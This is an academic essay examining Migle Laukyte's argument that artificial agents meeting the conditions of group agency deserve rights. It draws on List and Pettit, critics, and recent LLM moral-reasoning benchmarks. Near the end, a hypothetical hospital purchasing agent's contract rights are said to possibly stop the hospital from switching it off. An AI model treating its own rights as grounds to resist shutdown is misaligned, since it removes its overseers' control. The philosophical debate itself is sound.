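# Migle Laukyte on whether artificial agents should be recognized as agents with rights

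## What Laukyte asked, and what she means by an agent

Migle Laukyte is a legal scholar who writes on the legal status of artificial intelligence. In *Artificial agents among us* (2017), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, she asked whether a society that makes heavy use of artificial agents should recognize them as holders of rights. An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that acts in its environment with some independence from people. Corporations and other organized groups already have rights, although they are not human beings. Laukyte argues that an artificial agent that meets the conditions on which these groups have their rights should have similar rights, and that refusing them would be inconsistent. She calls an agent that society and the law recognize in this way an "agent proper". She does not say that any existing program qualifies. She considers a future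 in which engineers have built fully intelligent artificial agents, and asks how people should then relate to them.

Laukyte earned her doctorate at the University of Bologna with a dissertation on the regulation of intelligent computer programs, then did research at the European University Institute in Florence. She wrote the 2017 article at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), where she held a fellowship from September 2015 to June 2019. Her project there compared corporations with AI, according to UC3M's *Migle Laukyte*. She wanted to know how the law had treated entities it had never recognized before, especially corporations, and whether the same solutions could work for AI.

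Laukyte had already explored the question in two shorter papers. In *Artificial and autonomous* (2012), she considered extending autonomy and personhood, which the law ascribes to humans and corporations, to artificial agents, and granted that the discussion was hypothetical because nobody had yet built agents of the necessary kind. In *Artificial agents* (2014), she worked out how such agents' capacities would affect their status and how people ought to treat them. That paper drew largely on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is also the source of most of the concepts in the 2017 article. Laukyte has since moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, which lists her as associate professor in artificial intelligence and law. In 2021, she proposed seeing both corporations and AI as machines instead of persons.

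### Group agents, legal persons, moral agents and moral patients

A group agent is an organized collective, such as a corporation or a state, that acts as a single agent distinct from its members. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts firms, courts, universities and churches as group agents. Pedestrians who happen to share a street are not a group agent. Workers on strike cooperate, but they are not a group agent either, because each worker remains the agent of their own actions.

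List argues that talk of what a company intends is more than shorthand for what its managers intend. Economists and political scientists treat firms and states as goal-directed, and could not make sense of their behaviour otherwise. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without attributing a certain property to it, that is a provisional reason to believe the entity really has that property. The argument applies only to collectives whose behaviour cannot be explained in other terms.

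Legal personhood is a status rather than a kind of behaviour. Kurki (2023) explains in *Legal Personhood* that, on the usual understanding, legal persons are beings that hold rights or duties under some legal system, or at least have the capacity to hold rights. Western law has two main classes, natural persons (born human beings) and artificial persons (such as companies and states). The status does not require much ability. Kurki distinguishes active legal persons, such as adults of sound mind, from passive ones, such as infants, whose rights other people administer and who are not responsible for their actions.

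Moral philosophers also distinguish moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent can judge right and wrong, act on that judgment and be held responsible for the result. Parthemore and Whitby (2012) argue in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* that a moral agent must not only behave correctly but also do so for the appropriate reasons. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. Infants are moral patients but not yet moral agents. Corporations may be the reverse, because people readily blame them, but it is hard to say what would be bad for a corporation apart from what is bad for the people around it.

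Laukyte argues from agency, looking at what an artificial agent can do. Someone could also argue for robot rights on the grounds that robots are moral patients, for instance because they can suffer, but Laukyte counts it as an advantage of her approach that it does not depend on sentience. The comparison with corporations makes sense only in an argument from agency, because corporations were not given rights to protect them from suffering.

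### What she means by a right

Laukyte's working definition of a right, taken from Peter Jones's book *Rights* (1994), is an entitlement that others must acknowledge and respect. She combines it with the analysis of the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who in 1917 distinguished four things that lawyers called rights. A company that owns a warehouse has all four. It has a claim, the ability to demand something of someone, so it can tell trespassers to leave. It has a privilege, the freedom to do what no rule prohibits, so it can let the building stand empty. It has a power, the ability to change a legal situation, so it can sell the warehouse. It also has an immunity, because other people have no power to sell the building without its consent.

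A person can have one of these elements without another. In Kurki's example, Jane has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence. Jane has a privilege but no claim, so the neighbour has no duty to preserve her view. Laukyte's definition requires others to respect the entitlement, so it fits claims better than bare privileges like Jane's.

She adds that rights come with duties. An agent with the right to form a contract should also have the duty to perform it. In Hohfeld's scheme, a claim in one party corresponds to a duty in *another*. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has the claim and Maria the duty. Laukyte instead places the duty on the right-holder. That would be too strict as a general rule about rights. A New York court reasoned this way in 2014, when it found it inappropriate to give chimpanzees legal rights because they could not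 bear legal duties. Kurki points out that requiring both rights and duties for legal personhood would exclude infants and young children. The pairing is easier to defend for artificial agents, because the rights Laukyte has in mind are rights to act among other agents, and few people would sign a contract with a party that had no duty to keep it.

### The argument

Laukyte spreads her reasoning over the whole article. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

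1. Group agents have rights because they meet four conditions of agency: they are rational, they interact with other agents, others can hold them responsible, and they are persons in the sense that they can take part in a system of mutual obligations.
2. Group agents are not human, so being nonhuman does not disqualify an agent from having rights.
3. It is inconsistent to recognize rights for one kind of agent and deny them to another kind that meets the same conditions.
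4. Artificial agents can, at least in principle, meet the four conditions.
5. Therefore an artificial agent that does meet them should have rights similar to those of group agents.

The conclusion is a conditional, and it would follow from premises 1 to 3 even if no artificial agent ever met the conditions. Premise 4 is meant to show that the conditional has a use, and most of the article defends that premise. The first premise is the most open to doubt, because it is a claim about *why* groups have rights. Someone who thinks the law gives corporations rights only because doing so is useful to people can accept that corporations are rational, interactive and responsible, and still deny that they have rights for those reasons. Laukyte says that the legal recognition of corporations does not by itself justify their status, still less that of artificial agents. She thinks what matters is whether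 the reasons for recognizing corporations were good and also apply to artificial agents.

Laukyte was not the first to compare artificial agents with group agents. She credits earlier versions of the comparison to Lawrence Solum, who wrote on legal personhood for AI in 1992, and to Alan Singer. She thought List and Pettit seemed to reject it, since they contrasted the full agency of groups with a very simple robot. She replied that artificial agents include much more than robots. List later took up the comparison himself. He called Laukyte's 2014 and 2017 papers the most extensive earlier discussion he knew of, and noted that the first example of an agent in his book with Pettit was a robot.

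### Rationality

An agent, in the most general sense, is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view on which action is a matter of intention, and intention a matter of mental states that cause what the agent does. On that view one would have to settle whether a program has a mind before calling it an agent. Laukyte avoids the problem by adopting what List and Pettit call a basic account of agency, which describes an agent by the work its states do. An agent has:

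- representational states, which register how things are in its environment;
- motivational states, which specify how things should be;
- a capacity to process both, and to act so as to close the gap between them.

List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, desires tea, and walks to the kitchen. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes the theory as holding that each of the three features is necessary for agency and that together they are sufficient. On this theory, an agent needs neither consciousness nor a particular kind of body.

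Laukyte explains the account with a thermostat. Suppose its representational state corresponds to a room temperature of 15 °C and its motivational state to the 25 °C that somebody has set. A thermostat would normally turn up the heat. Now suppose this one processes the two states and brings the temperature down to 10 °C, although it is not broken and was designed to reach the set temperature. It still has both kinds of state, and it still acts, but Laukyte says it is not a rational agent because no one could make rational sense of how it gets from those states to that action.

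List and Pettit set out three standards for making rational sense of an agent. The agent's attitudes (its representational and motivational states) should fit its environment, one another, and its actions. The odd thermostat does well on the first two, since its reading of 15 °C is accurate and is consistent with its target of 25 °C. It fails the third because its action doesn't fit those attitudes. A thermostat that heated an already warm room because of a faulty sensor would fail the first standard instead, since its action would suit its reading but the reading would be false.

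Laukyte claims only that one can explain what a device such as a thermostat does *as if* it were rational. A thermostat does not want or intend anything, and a device is not rational just because it correctly carries out its makers' instructions. She relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of explaining an entity's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. One can take this stance toward a person, an animal or an artefact. The beliefs and desires are tools of interpretation, so an observer can judge whether an action is consistent with a piece of reasoning without knowing what went on inside the agent. People already judge companies this way, though companies have no conscious mind of their own either, and Laukyte sees no reason not to judge artificial agents by the same standards.

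List uses the same idea to reach a stronger conclusion. On his reading of Dennett, an entity really is an intentional agent if one can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour from the intentional stance. But the stance has to help explain the behaviour. It doesn't help with a volcano or the solar system, which physics explains better, and it is doubtful that it adds much for a thermostat, whose sensor and switch account for everything that happens. Laukyte requires only that the behaviour be consistent with some piece of reasoning, so an ordinary thermostat qualifies. She accepts this, writing that a thermostat may pass a test of rationality, but that nobody would give it rights on that account or hold it responsible for failing.

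So the condition of rationality excludes very little. That need not be a fault in a first condition, and it is useful that the condition treats groups and programs alike. Its weakness is that it gives a yes or a no, while artificial agents differ mostly by degree. A thermostat and a program that plans and carries out a month of work both satisfy the basic account. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, instead proposes a profile that rates a system on its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the surrounding world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. The thermostat and the program would have very different profiles, and people presumably have systems like the program in mind when they discuss rights for artificial agents.

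### Interaction

Laukyte argues that the thermostat's rationality does not suffice for agency because agents act in an environment that other agents shape. She therefore makes interaction the second condition of agency. Group agents meet this condition in two ways. Their members must interact to form a group, and the group deals with other individuals and groups whenever it acts. Artificial agents also have a social ability, since they interact with one another and with people, and many of their actions make sense only where there are other agents and social institutions.

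From here she tries to get to rights in four steps. When agents interact, whether on the basis of code or reasoning, the actions of some affect others. When the effect is large enough, it harms or benefits somebody. Harm or benefit raises the question of right and wrong. One can then ask whether someone is entitled to the benefit or responsible for the harm. She adds that these questions make sense only if the agent is autonomous in some way. She also argues that agents that interact tend to take on different roles, and one can then ask what others may expect of an agent in a given role and what the agent needs to fill it, which may include rights.

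The steps show how questions of entitlement come up, but not that the artificial agent is the one with the entitlement. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, there has been an interaction that caused harm, and somebody has to ask who was in the right. But the pedestrian may hold the only right in the case, and the company that runs the robot may bear all the responsibility. The robot would be a party in its own name only if it could answer for the accident or could itself be wronged, and interaction doesn't guarantee either.

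The condition itself is also ambiguous. Laukyte first describes an agent that can interact intelligently with other agents, and later one that interacts sensibly. Some artificial agents have this ability and others lack it. But when she defines interaction, she calls it a matter of fact. Any agent interacts, perhaps minimally, just by acting, because every environment contains other agents that act on it or are affected by what it does. By this definition a thermostat interacts, since it warms the people in the room, so the condition cannot explain why a thermostat has no rights, which is the reason Laukyte introduced it.

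Laukyte gives two different accounts of how the four conditions are related. In her introduction, she says that responsibility and personhood can be derived from rationality and interaction, so an agent that is rational and interacts would meet all four. The thermostat would then be a responsible person with a title to rights, which she plainly does not want. After discussing interaction, she says instead that an agent can be rational, interact, fill a role and do others good or harm, and still not meet all the conditions for having rights. Her argument needs this second account. Responsibility and personhood have to be further conditions that a thermostat cannot meet, and the case for giving rights to an artificial agent depends on whether that agent can meet them.

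## Whether an artificial agent can be held responsible

Laukyte takes her account of responsibility from List and Pettit. They hold that we can properly hold an agent responsible for something when it meets three conditions:

- it faces a normatively significant choice, one in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong;
- it has a capacity for normative judgment, so it can get at the relevant evidence and judge its options in that light;
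- it has control over which option it takes.

List and Pettit think group agents can meet all three conditions. Laukyte argues that artificial agents can too, or at least that they can in principle meet any condition that groups can. A thermostat cannot make normative judgments, so this is where her account first separates it from the agents she wants to recognize.

Laukyte illustrates judgment with a case in which several people claim the same resource. An agent that can judge the case recognizes that refusing someone may harm them, that need can strengthen a claim, and that some ways of dividing the resource are fairer than others. She criticizes List and Pettit for never explaining what makes an action good or right, which she calls a "gaping hole" in their account. But she doesn't try to provide an explanation herself, because people who share a moral theory still disagree about particular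 cases, and people manage to judge such cases without a moral theory.

### The comparison with negligence

Laukyte supports the three conditions by comparing them with the law of negligence. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, that the breach was a proximate (natural and foreseeable) cause of harm, and that they suffered damage. Laukyte argues that each condition of responsibility underlies one or more of these elements. Duty and damage presuppose a significant choice, and proximate cause presupposes control. Breach presupposes a capacity for judgment, because the defendant must have been able to understand what was at stake. She takes the comparison to show that List and Pettit have identified what we presuppose when we hold someone responsible, not that the law is justified.

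Negligence law fits the conditions of choice and control well, but not the condition of judgment. List quotes a referee who points out that the standard in negligence is objective. A court asks whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would, so a driver who sincerely thought he was being careful can still be in breach. A court could therefore find a robot's conduct unreasonable without asking whether the robot can make moral judgments, and could make the owner pay, much as employers pay for their employees' mistakes. List accepts that this kind of legal responsibility may exist without moral agency. If so, negligence law gives Laukyte little support on judgment, the condition where she most needs it.

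### A robot and a child soldier

Her main example is a military robot in a war zone that comes upon a child soldier about to shoot at civilians. The robot can fire, disable the child in some other way, or do nothing. Each option has moral consequences, which is enough to make the choice normatively significant. Moral considerations need not play any part in how the robot decides, because this condition is about the situation, not the agent.

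To judge the situation, the robot needs to know that the figure is a child, that the weapon is real, and that the people in danger are civilians. Laukyte sets this requirement aside because humans and groups can lack information too. The robot must then recognize which facts matter morally and decide whether it is worse to use deadly force on a child or to let the child shoot civilians. A robot that classified the child as an armed combatant and fired only because its rules permitted it might do what a conscientious soldier would have done, but it would not have weighed these two evils.

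The example can easily be extended to control, though Laukyte does not do so. If an officer has to approve every shot, the officer controls the outcome, and the robot has control only if its own assessment determines what happens. Laukyte grants that control comes in degrees. Even a person who can solve such a dilemma in the abstract may lose control of it when they have to do the killing, so Laukyte would decide each case on its merits.

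### Judgment without members

Laukyte says judgment is clearly the hardest condition for an artificial agent to meet. The comparison with groups also helps her least here, because List and Pettit ascribe normative judgment to a group through the individuals who form it. A company can tell right from wrong because the people on its board or ethics committee can. Laukyte acknowledges that an artificial agent has no members to do this for it. The fact that organizations made up of human beings can make moral judgments is therefore no evidence that something without human parts could.

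A referee raised a similar worry with List. He answered that what matters is whether we can challenge an entity with normative reasons and get reasons back, whatever mechanism makes this possible. Pettit calls such an entity "conversable". This resolves the objection in principle, but someone still has to build an alternative mechanism.

Laukyte has two replies of her own, one of which is that the ability may develop. Robots can learn by observing people, and if those people behave rightly, the robots will come to do so too. They may not understand what is right about the behaviour they copy, but she sees nothing in their programming that rules out such understanding in future. Her conclusion is conditional, so she strictly needs only the possibility. Still, she does not describe how an agent would progress from copying behaviour to judging it, and seeing no obstacle is a weak reason to believe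 that it could.

Her other reply is to extend the intentional stance to moral behaviour and interpret the robot's actions as the result of practical reasoning. Suppose a robot has learned from soldiers' conduct to hold its fire around small figures. Its behaviour will usually fit the reasoning that one should spare children. But it will also spare a short adult who is shooting into a crowd, and fire at a tall twelve-year-old. The interpretation fails once the cases vary enough, so this reply helps only for an agent whose behaviour keeps making moral sense in unfamiliar situations. Anyone who agrees with Parthemore and Whitby that a moral agent must act for the appropriate reasons will also want to know what produced the behaviour, which the intentional stance doesn't address.

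The replies are also in tension. Artificial agents don't need to develop the real ability to judge if it is enough to behave as if they had judged, but if they do need it, taking the intentional stance toward them cannot give it to them.

### What language models have changed

Laukyte wrote in 2017 that artificial agents do not engage in the practical reasoning that moral situations call for. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have made that statement out of date. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing what a good analysis should contain. Earlier tests had asked models for open-ended analyses and scored them against the rubrics, and strong models got only about 60 to 75 percent. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write rubrics, as the philosophers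 had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics.

They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria in the original rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one particular line of argument. After Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite those criteria, the average score for the open-ended analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

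Laukyte describes judgment as the ability to recognize information as morally relevant and draw moral conclusions from it. Models can now do this for written dilemmas, so she no longer has to treat it as a future ability. Zhu and Lazar's results are weaker evidence of judgment in a fuller sense. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2 percent of the philosophers' content, almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so listing the considerations is probably the easy part of judgment. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and leave open whether models make their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

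The robot in the war zone would also have to notice the moral problem without anyone pointing it out. Kilov, Lazar and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025 by hiding the morally relevant features of a scenario among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people on this test, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, although models had generally beaten non-experts on standard cases. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may do better. But this kind of test is closer than a rubric to what the robot in Laukyte's example would have to do.

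### Control, neurons and designers

List and Pettit argue that a group can control its actions even though it acts only through its members, just as a person's neurons do not prevent the person from controlling theirs. Laukyte extends the comparison to the designers of artificial agents. She argues that designers do not deprive an artificial agent of all control, because it keeps some autonomy, without which nobody would recognize it as an agent.

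That last step needs more support, because a thermostat may be an agent on the basic account of agency, and nobody thinks it has the control that responsibility requires. The comparison with neurons also has a problem. List points out that human beings constitute a group agent but typically only cause an AI system to exist. Neurons are like the members of a group, since they are parts of the agent and are at work whenever it acts. A designer is separate from the robot and may have finished work years before it acts. The robot's counterpart to neurons would be its processors and code.

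List's distinction does not undermine Laukyte's conclusion and may support it. What a group thinks and does depends on what its members think and do, so theorists of group agency have to work hard to show that the group is more than its members. An AI system in operation does not depend on its designers in this way. List compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Designers are more like parents than like neurons, although a designer can often specify a system's goals in advance, which parents cannot do for a child.

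### Two kinds of autonomy

Laukyte concedes two differences between groups and artificial agents. One is that a group is made up of other agents, while an artificial agent generally is not. She replies that a group's agency is not the sum of its members' agency, so a robot's lack of members is no reason to reject the comparison. This is a fair answer about agency in general, but it does not help with moral judgment, which she has already accepted that groups exercise through their members.

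Groups and artificial agents also differ in their kind of autonomy. A group's attitudes depend on those of its members and on how it is organized. For example, a group run by a dictator adopts the dictator's attitudes, while a democratic group adopts the majority's. An outsider often cannot derive the group's attitudes from the members', for instance because its procedures are informal or because its culture has shaped what the members believe. Laukyte follows List and Pettit in attributing the group's autonomy to this difficulty. An artificial agent, by contrast, receives its autonomy from its makers and can then extend it. She gives three marks of such autonomy: the agent learns from experience, acts over the long term, and does so without the direct control of humans or other agents.

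She also writes that a properly autonomous agent can choose its ends as well as its means. None of the three marks requires this, since a program could spend years learning, unsupervised, how to pursue a goal that somebody else gave it.

Critics might say that design limits leave artificial agents with too little autonomy to be responsible members of society, while groups have enough because their members are fully autonomous. Laukyte calls this the minimum threshold argument and gives two replies. The first is that the limits come from present technology, and engineers may one day overcome them. The second is that a minimum degree of autonomy means little unless we consider how an agent exercises it, which groups do through members and procedures and artificial agents do through their design. The first reply is reasonable, but in making it she accepts that there may be a threshold and that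 artificial agents were still below it. The second doesn't remove the threshold, because young children also exercise their autonomy in their own way, and we still ask whether they have enough of it to be blamed.

### Responsibility gaps and licences

List defends AI responsibility in much the same way as Laukyte, but adds a practical reason for taking it seriously. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List expects AI to produce more of them, because a system could do something we would blame a human being for even if everyone who designed, owned, operated and regulated it had been careful.

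List does not conclude that the system must then be responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is to blame, and the hurricane isn't blameworthy either. To be responsible, an entity must have moral agency, knowledge and control, a variant of the list of capacities Laukyte uses. List states explicitly that a moral agent must be able to respond appropriately to its normative judgments as well as make them. This addition is useful for language models, since a model could write an excellent rubric for judging conduct without following it.

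List proposes a kind of licence, under which regulators would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives could bear responsibility for what it does, perhaps with assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. An army could deploy the robot in Laukyte's example only if the robot met his conditions or if representatives took full responsibility for it. Where building a responsible system is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault.

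These alternatives make the proposal practical, but they also weaken the link between responsibility gaps and AI responsibility. A regulator could make people pay for all the harm a system does without deciding whether the system is a moral agent. The gaps are a good reason to make somebody liable, but a much weaker reason for that to be the machine, particularly if it owns nothing.

### The argument from an engineered history

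The Helsinki philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), used the same analogy between groups and robots to reach the opposite result. They do not cite Laukyte, and their argument is not a reply to her. It develops Mäkelä's earlier case against holding groups morally responsible, on the grounds that members give a group its purposes and stay in control of everything it does. Robots can act without continuous human control, so that case does not fully carry over to them. Critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, and engineers then promise to build it. Hakli and Mäkelä grant all the capacities, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection, and object to how the robot got them. Their reasoning runs as follows:

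1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous with respect to a value or goal that it was compelled to have, meaning one that it cannot shed and did not arrange to have.
3. A robot needs some goal that its makers programmed into it, such as a reward function to maximize, or it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn.
4. The robot cannot shed this goal.
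5. Therefore the goal is compelled, and the robot is not responsible for actions that are rooted in it.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two professors. Ann loves philosophy and works on it twelve hours a day. Beth, after years of reflection, has decided that other things matter more. Their dean has Beth brainwashed into holding Ann's values. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are psychologically alike in every relevant respect. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots are like Beth. Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to erase, but Mele extends the idea to a being that a devil creates with fixed values.

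Laukyte's appeal to consistency does not counter this argument, because Hakli and Mäkelä treat groups and robots alike and hold neither responsible. Her three marks of autonomy do not counter it either, because they describe what Hakli and Mäkelä regard as autonomy in the engineers' sense. Philosophers usually mean something more by autonomy, such as the ability to reflect on one's desires and change them.

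She could do better by disputing the fourth premise. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, but after a crisis he gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do this, but they have already granted, for the sake of argument, robots that reflect critically on their values and adopt the ones best supported by reasons. Such a robot might revise its starting goal, and Laukyte does say that an autonomous agent can select its ends. Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that this kind of reflection couldn't change the starting goal, which is a claim about how engineers build robots and could be false for some robots.

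Another objection is that human beings did not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters, and that programming is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. Yet they also say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. Evolution could then compel people too, and any basic human desire that nobody can shed would undermine responsibility in the same way. List's comparison with parents also supports this objection, although he mentions the Helsinki argument only as a contrary position, without answering it.

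Hakli and Mäkelä restated their argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and added that robots cannot bear partial responsibility as members of human-machine teams either. Gudmunsen replies to them in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though some theories constrain the design more than others.

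In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) names Laukyte and List among those who build control into the idea of intentional agency, and objects that we cannot take this for granted outside the human case. The objection applies to Laukyte's remark that an agent without control would not be recognized as an agent. Courtenage regards design as a form of covert manipulation, which affects companies as well as machines. Companies escape this problem because their human members bring their own ability to choose, so he treats the two differently because of the structural difference that Laukyte set aside. His one exception is a machine whose design is so abstract that it hardly influences what the machine chooses.

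That exception is in tension with List's licensing scheme. A regulator would probably want the makers of a military robot to determine in detail how it behaves toward children, and one method List considers is programming moral constraints into the system. If Courtenage is right, the more tightly the makers constrained the robot's conduct, the weaker the case would be for holding the robot itself responsible.

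## Whether an artificial agent can be a person, and which rights would follow

Personhood is the last of Laukyte's four conditions. She again follows List and Pettit, who hold a performative view of personhood, on which a person is anything that can take part competently in a system of mutual obligations, whatever it is made of. A company that rents an office qualifies because it can pay the rent, demand that the landlord repair the roof, and understand through its staff what the lease requires. A cat living in the building does not, although it acts on its surroundings and deals with the tenants every day.

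Laukyte rejects two other ways of deciding who is a person. One is to look for likeness to human beings. She objects that a mannequin looks human but has none of the features that make us call a human being a person. She grants that a robot's appearance affects how people treat it, but that doesn't make the robot a person. The other way, which List and Pettit call intrinsicist, is to look for an inner essence. She objects that questions about essence are too speculative, and that the principles they yield can be interpreted in any number of ways.

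The mannequin example is a good answer to the argument from likeness. The objection to essences is weaker, because a property can be hard to detect and still be the one that matters. Someone who thinks persons must be conscious can admit that consciousness is hard to test for without agreeing to test for something easier instead.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, go further than Laukyte by criticizing traditional theories for tying moral standing to properties such as rationality, sentience and species membership. Laukyte calls her view "performative-relational" because an agent exercises its competence among other agents. But competence is still a property of the agent, and on her view an agent without it is not a person, even if people are fond of it.

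### The Turing-test argument

To extend the performative view from groups to artificial agents, Laukyte compares it with the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether one could do well in an imitation game, by answering written messages as a human being would. Laukyte borrows only the general idea of testing for an intangible quality by looking at what an entity can do. Her argument has three premises:

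1. The performative view belongs to a class of approaches that all test for an intangible quality in this way.
2. The quality is either personhood or something closely associated with it, such as consciousness or intelligence, so that an entity with one of these qualities can hardly lack the others.
3. These approaches test whether entities other than group agents have the quality.

Laukyte concludes that the whole class of approaches supports ascribing personhood, in List and Pettit's sense, to artificial agents. Her examples include Martine Rothblatt's work on consciousness and Dennett's on intelligence.

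The second premise conflicts with what Laukyte says about groups. She writes that group agents and artificial agents both lack a conscious mind like a human being's, yet she counts groups as persons. If something could hardly be a person without being conscious, groups would have to be conscious or else not be persons.

In support of the premise, Laukyte asks whether a conscious, intelligent being could really lack personhood. She could retreat to the weaker claim that no such being could, which still allows that some persons are not conscious. But this claim would help only conscious artificial agents, and she has said that artificial agents are not conscious. It also fails on the performative view, because a dog is conscious and fairly intelligent but cannot make a promise.

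The tests having the same form doesn't help much either. A driving test and a piano exam both judge an ability by performance, but passing a piano exam doesn't qualify someone for a driving licence.

But Laukyte doesn't need this argument. Smith (2018), in *The Curious Case of Ronald McDonald's Claim to Rights*, quotes List and Pettit as saying that if a Martian, a robot or a specially trained chimpanzee could engage with us on the basis of commonly recognized obligations, we would have every reason to admit it to "the community of persons". This conclusion follows directly from defining a person by performance. It remains to be seen whether a particular artificial agent performs well enough, and we can't settle that with a general argument about kinds of test.

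Laukyte seems to raise the standard at one point when she asks whether an agent can perform in a "socially congruent and beneficial manner". A skilled fraudster does not benefit society, but he understands obligations well, and we need to count him as a person to hold him to them. List and Pettit's original standard, which requires only competence, suits her purpose better.

### Enabling rights

Laukyte argues that an agent that counts as a responsible person should have rights that let it exercise the capacities that make it one. She calls these enabling rights and compares them with the primary goods that the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Primary goods are things a rational person presumably wants whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

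Rawls's primary goods and enabling rights both assume that agents have powers of reason, and both are meant to let agents use those powers. But Rawls's list is the same for everyone, while each enabling right is tailored to a particular capacity. An artificial agent that could trade but had no grasp of politics might have a right to make contracts but no right to vote. Enabling rights are also more inclusive in one respect, because any agent with the relevant capacity could hold them, human or not.

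Laukyte says that how specific artificial agents' rights should be depends on the case, including the kind of society people want to shape. She warns that the more broadly we describe a capacity, the more agents will have it, and the more equal their rights will be. For example, even a thermostat would have a right based on rationality alone.

Having a capacity is not in itself a reason to have a right to use it. A program may be very good at guessing passwords, for example, but that does not give it a right to guess them. Laukyte accepts that a right needs further reasons and writes of capacities "worthy of protection", but she gives no method for identifying them.

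Smith has a principle that would help determine which rights follow from personhood. She argues that persons have whatever rights they need to perform as persons, including rights to speak, to associate with others and to enter contracts. An agent cannot take part in mutual obligations unless it has the opportunity to take them on freely. Smith's principle also allows rights to vary, because persons stand in different relations to one another and may need different rights to perform their roles. She uses it to explain why companies and human beings typically have different rights although both are persons.

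### A purchasing agent

Laukyte gives the example of an agent with the right to form a contract and the duty to perform it, but she does not develop it. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent compares suppliers, negotiates prices and agrees to buy surgical gloves for €4,000.

If it orders on the hospital's behalf, the hospital is the buyer and owes the money, and the program needs no rights of its own. Laukyte's proposal makes a difference only if the program is the buyer. It would then have the following rights and duties:

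| Right or duty | In the example | Capacity it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make the contract | By accepting the offer, the program binds itself and the supplier | Understanding the terms, and that acceptance is binding |
| Duty to perform it | The program must pay €4,000 | Keeping track of the commitment, treating it as a reason to act, and controlling the money |
| Claim to the other side's performance | The program can demand the gloves | Noticing that a delivery is late or faulty, and complaining |

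A program that negotiates well but owns nothing could make a contract and then be unable to perform its duty under it. The right to contract is therefore not much use without a right to own property, and the claim to delivery is not much use without some way to sue. List mentions these rights together when he explains what companies and universities need to function. Because some rights work only in combination, there is a limit to how narrowly lawmakers could tailor an enabling right.

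It is also unsettled who pays if the program breaks the contract. If its account is empty, the supplier has a claim but cannot collect. The hospital might exploit this by giving the program very little money and having it place the risky orders. The roboticist Noel Sharkey similarly objected that manufacturers wanted legal personhood for robots so that they could escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that the legal personhood of companies does not absolve their directors, and that people who design, authorize or operate an AI system could likewise remain responsible. Compulsory insurance under his licensing scheme would protect the supplier, though whoever paid the premiums would then bear most of the burden of the program's duty.

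Laukyte does not discuss breach, or what would happen if the hospital installed a new version of the program or ran two copies of it before the bill was due. A company's entry in a public register settles which company owes the money. An artificial agent would need something similar before anyone could safely extend credit to it.

### Human benefit and the shared environment

The program's rights might also conflict with people's rights. If it had a right to complete its contracts, the hospital might not be free to switch it off. Laukyte therefore asks how the rights of nonhuman agents can coexist with human rights.

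List and Pettit argue that group agents should have rights only insofar as this benefits human beings. Laukyte calls this the anthropocentric viewpoint. She finds it reasonable for groups, because people create them and they could not exist without people. But she points out that people also depend on groups, since nobody lives in complete isolation. She builds what she calls the inter-relational viewpoint on this mutual dependence. She asks what kind of social environment we would create by giving rights to nonhuman agents, and whether we would like to live in it, rather than how humans would benefit from those rights. She reasons that people are part of this environment and thrive when it does.

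Mutual dependence does not settle whose good should count. People depend on oxygen, but that is no reason to give oxygen rights. Laukyte accepts the human-benefit criterion for groups because people create them, and the same reason applies to artificial agents, which people also create.

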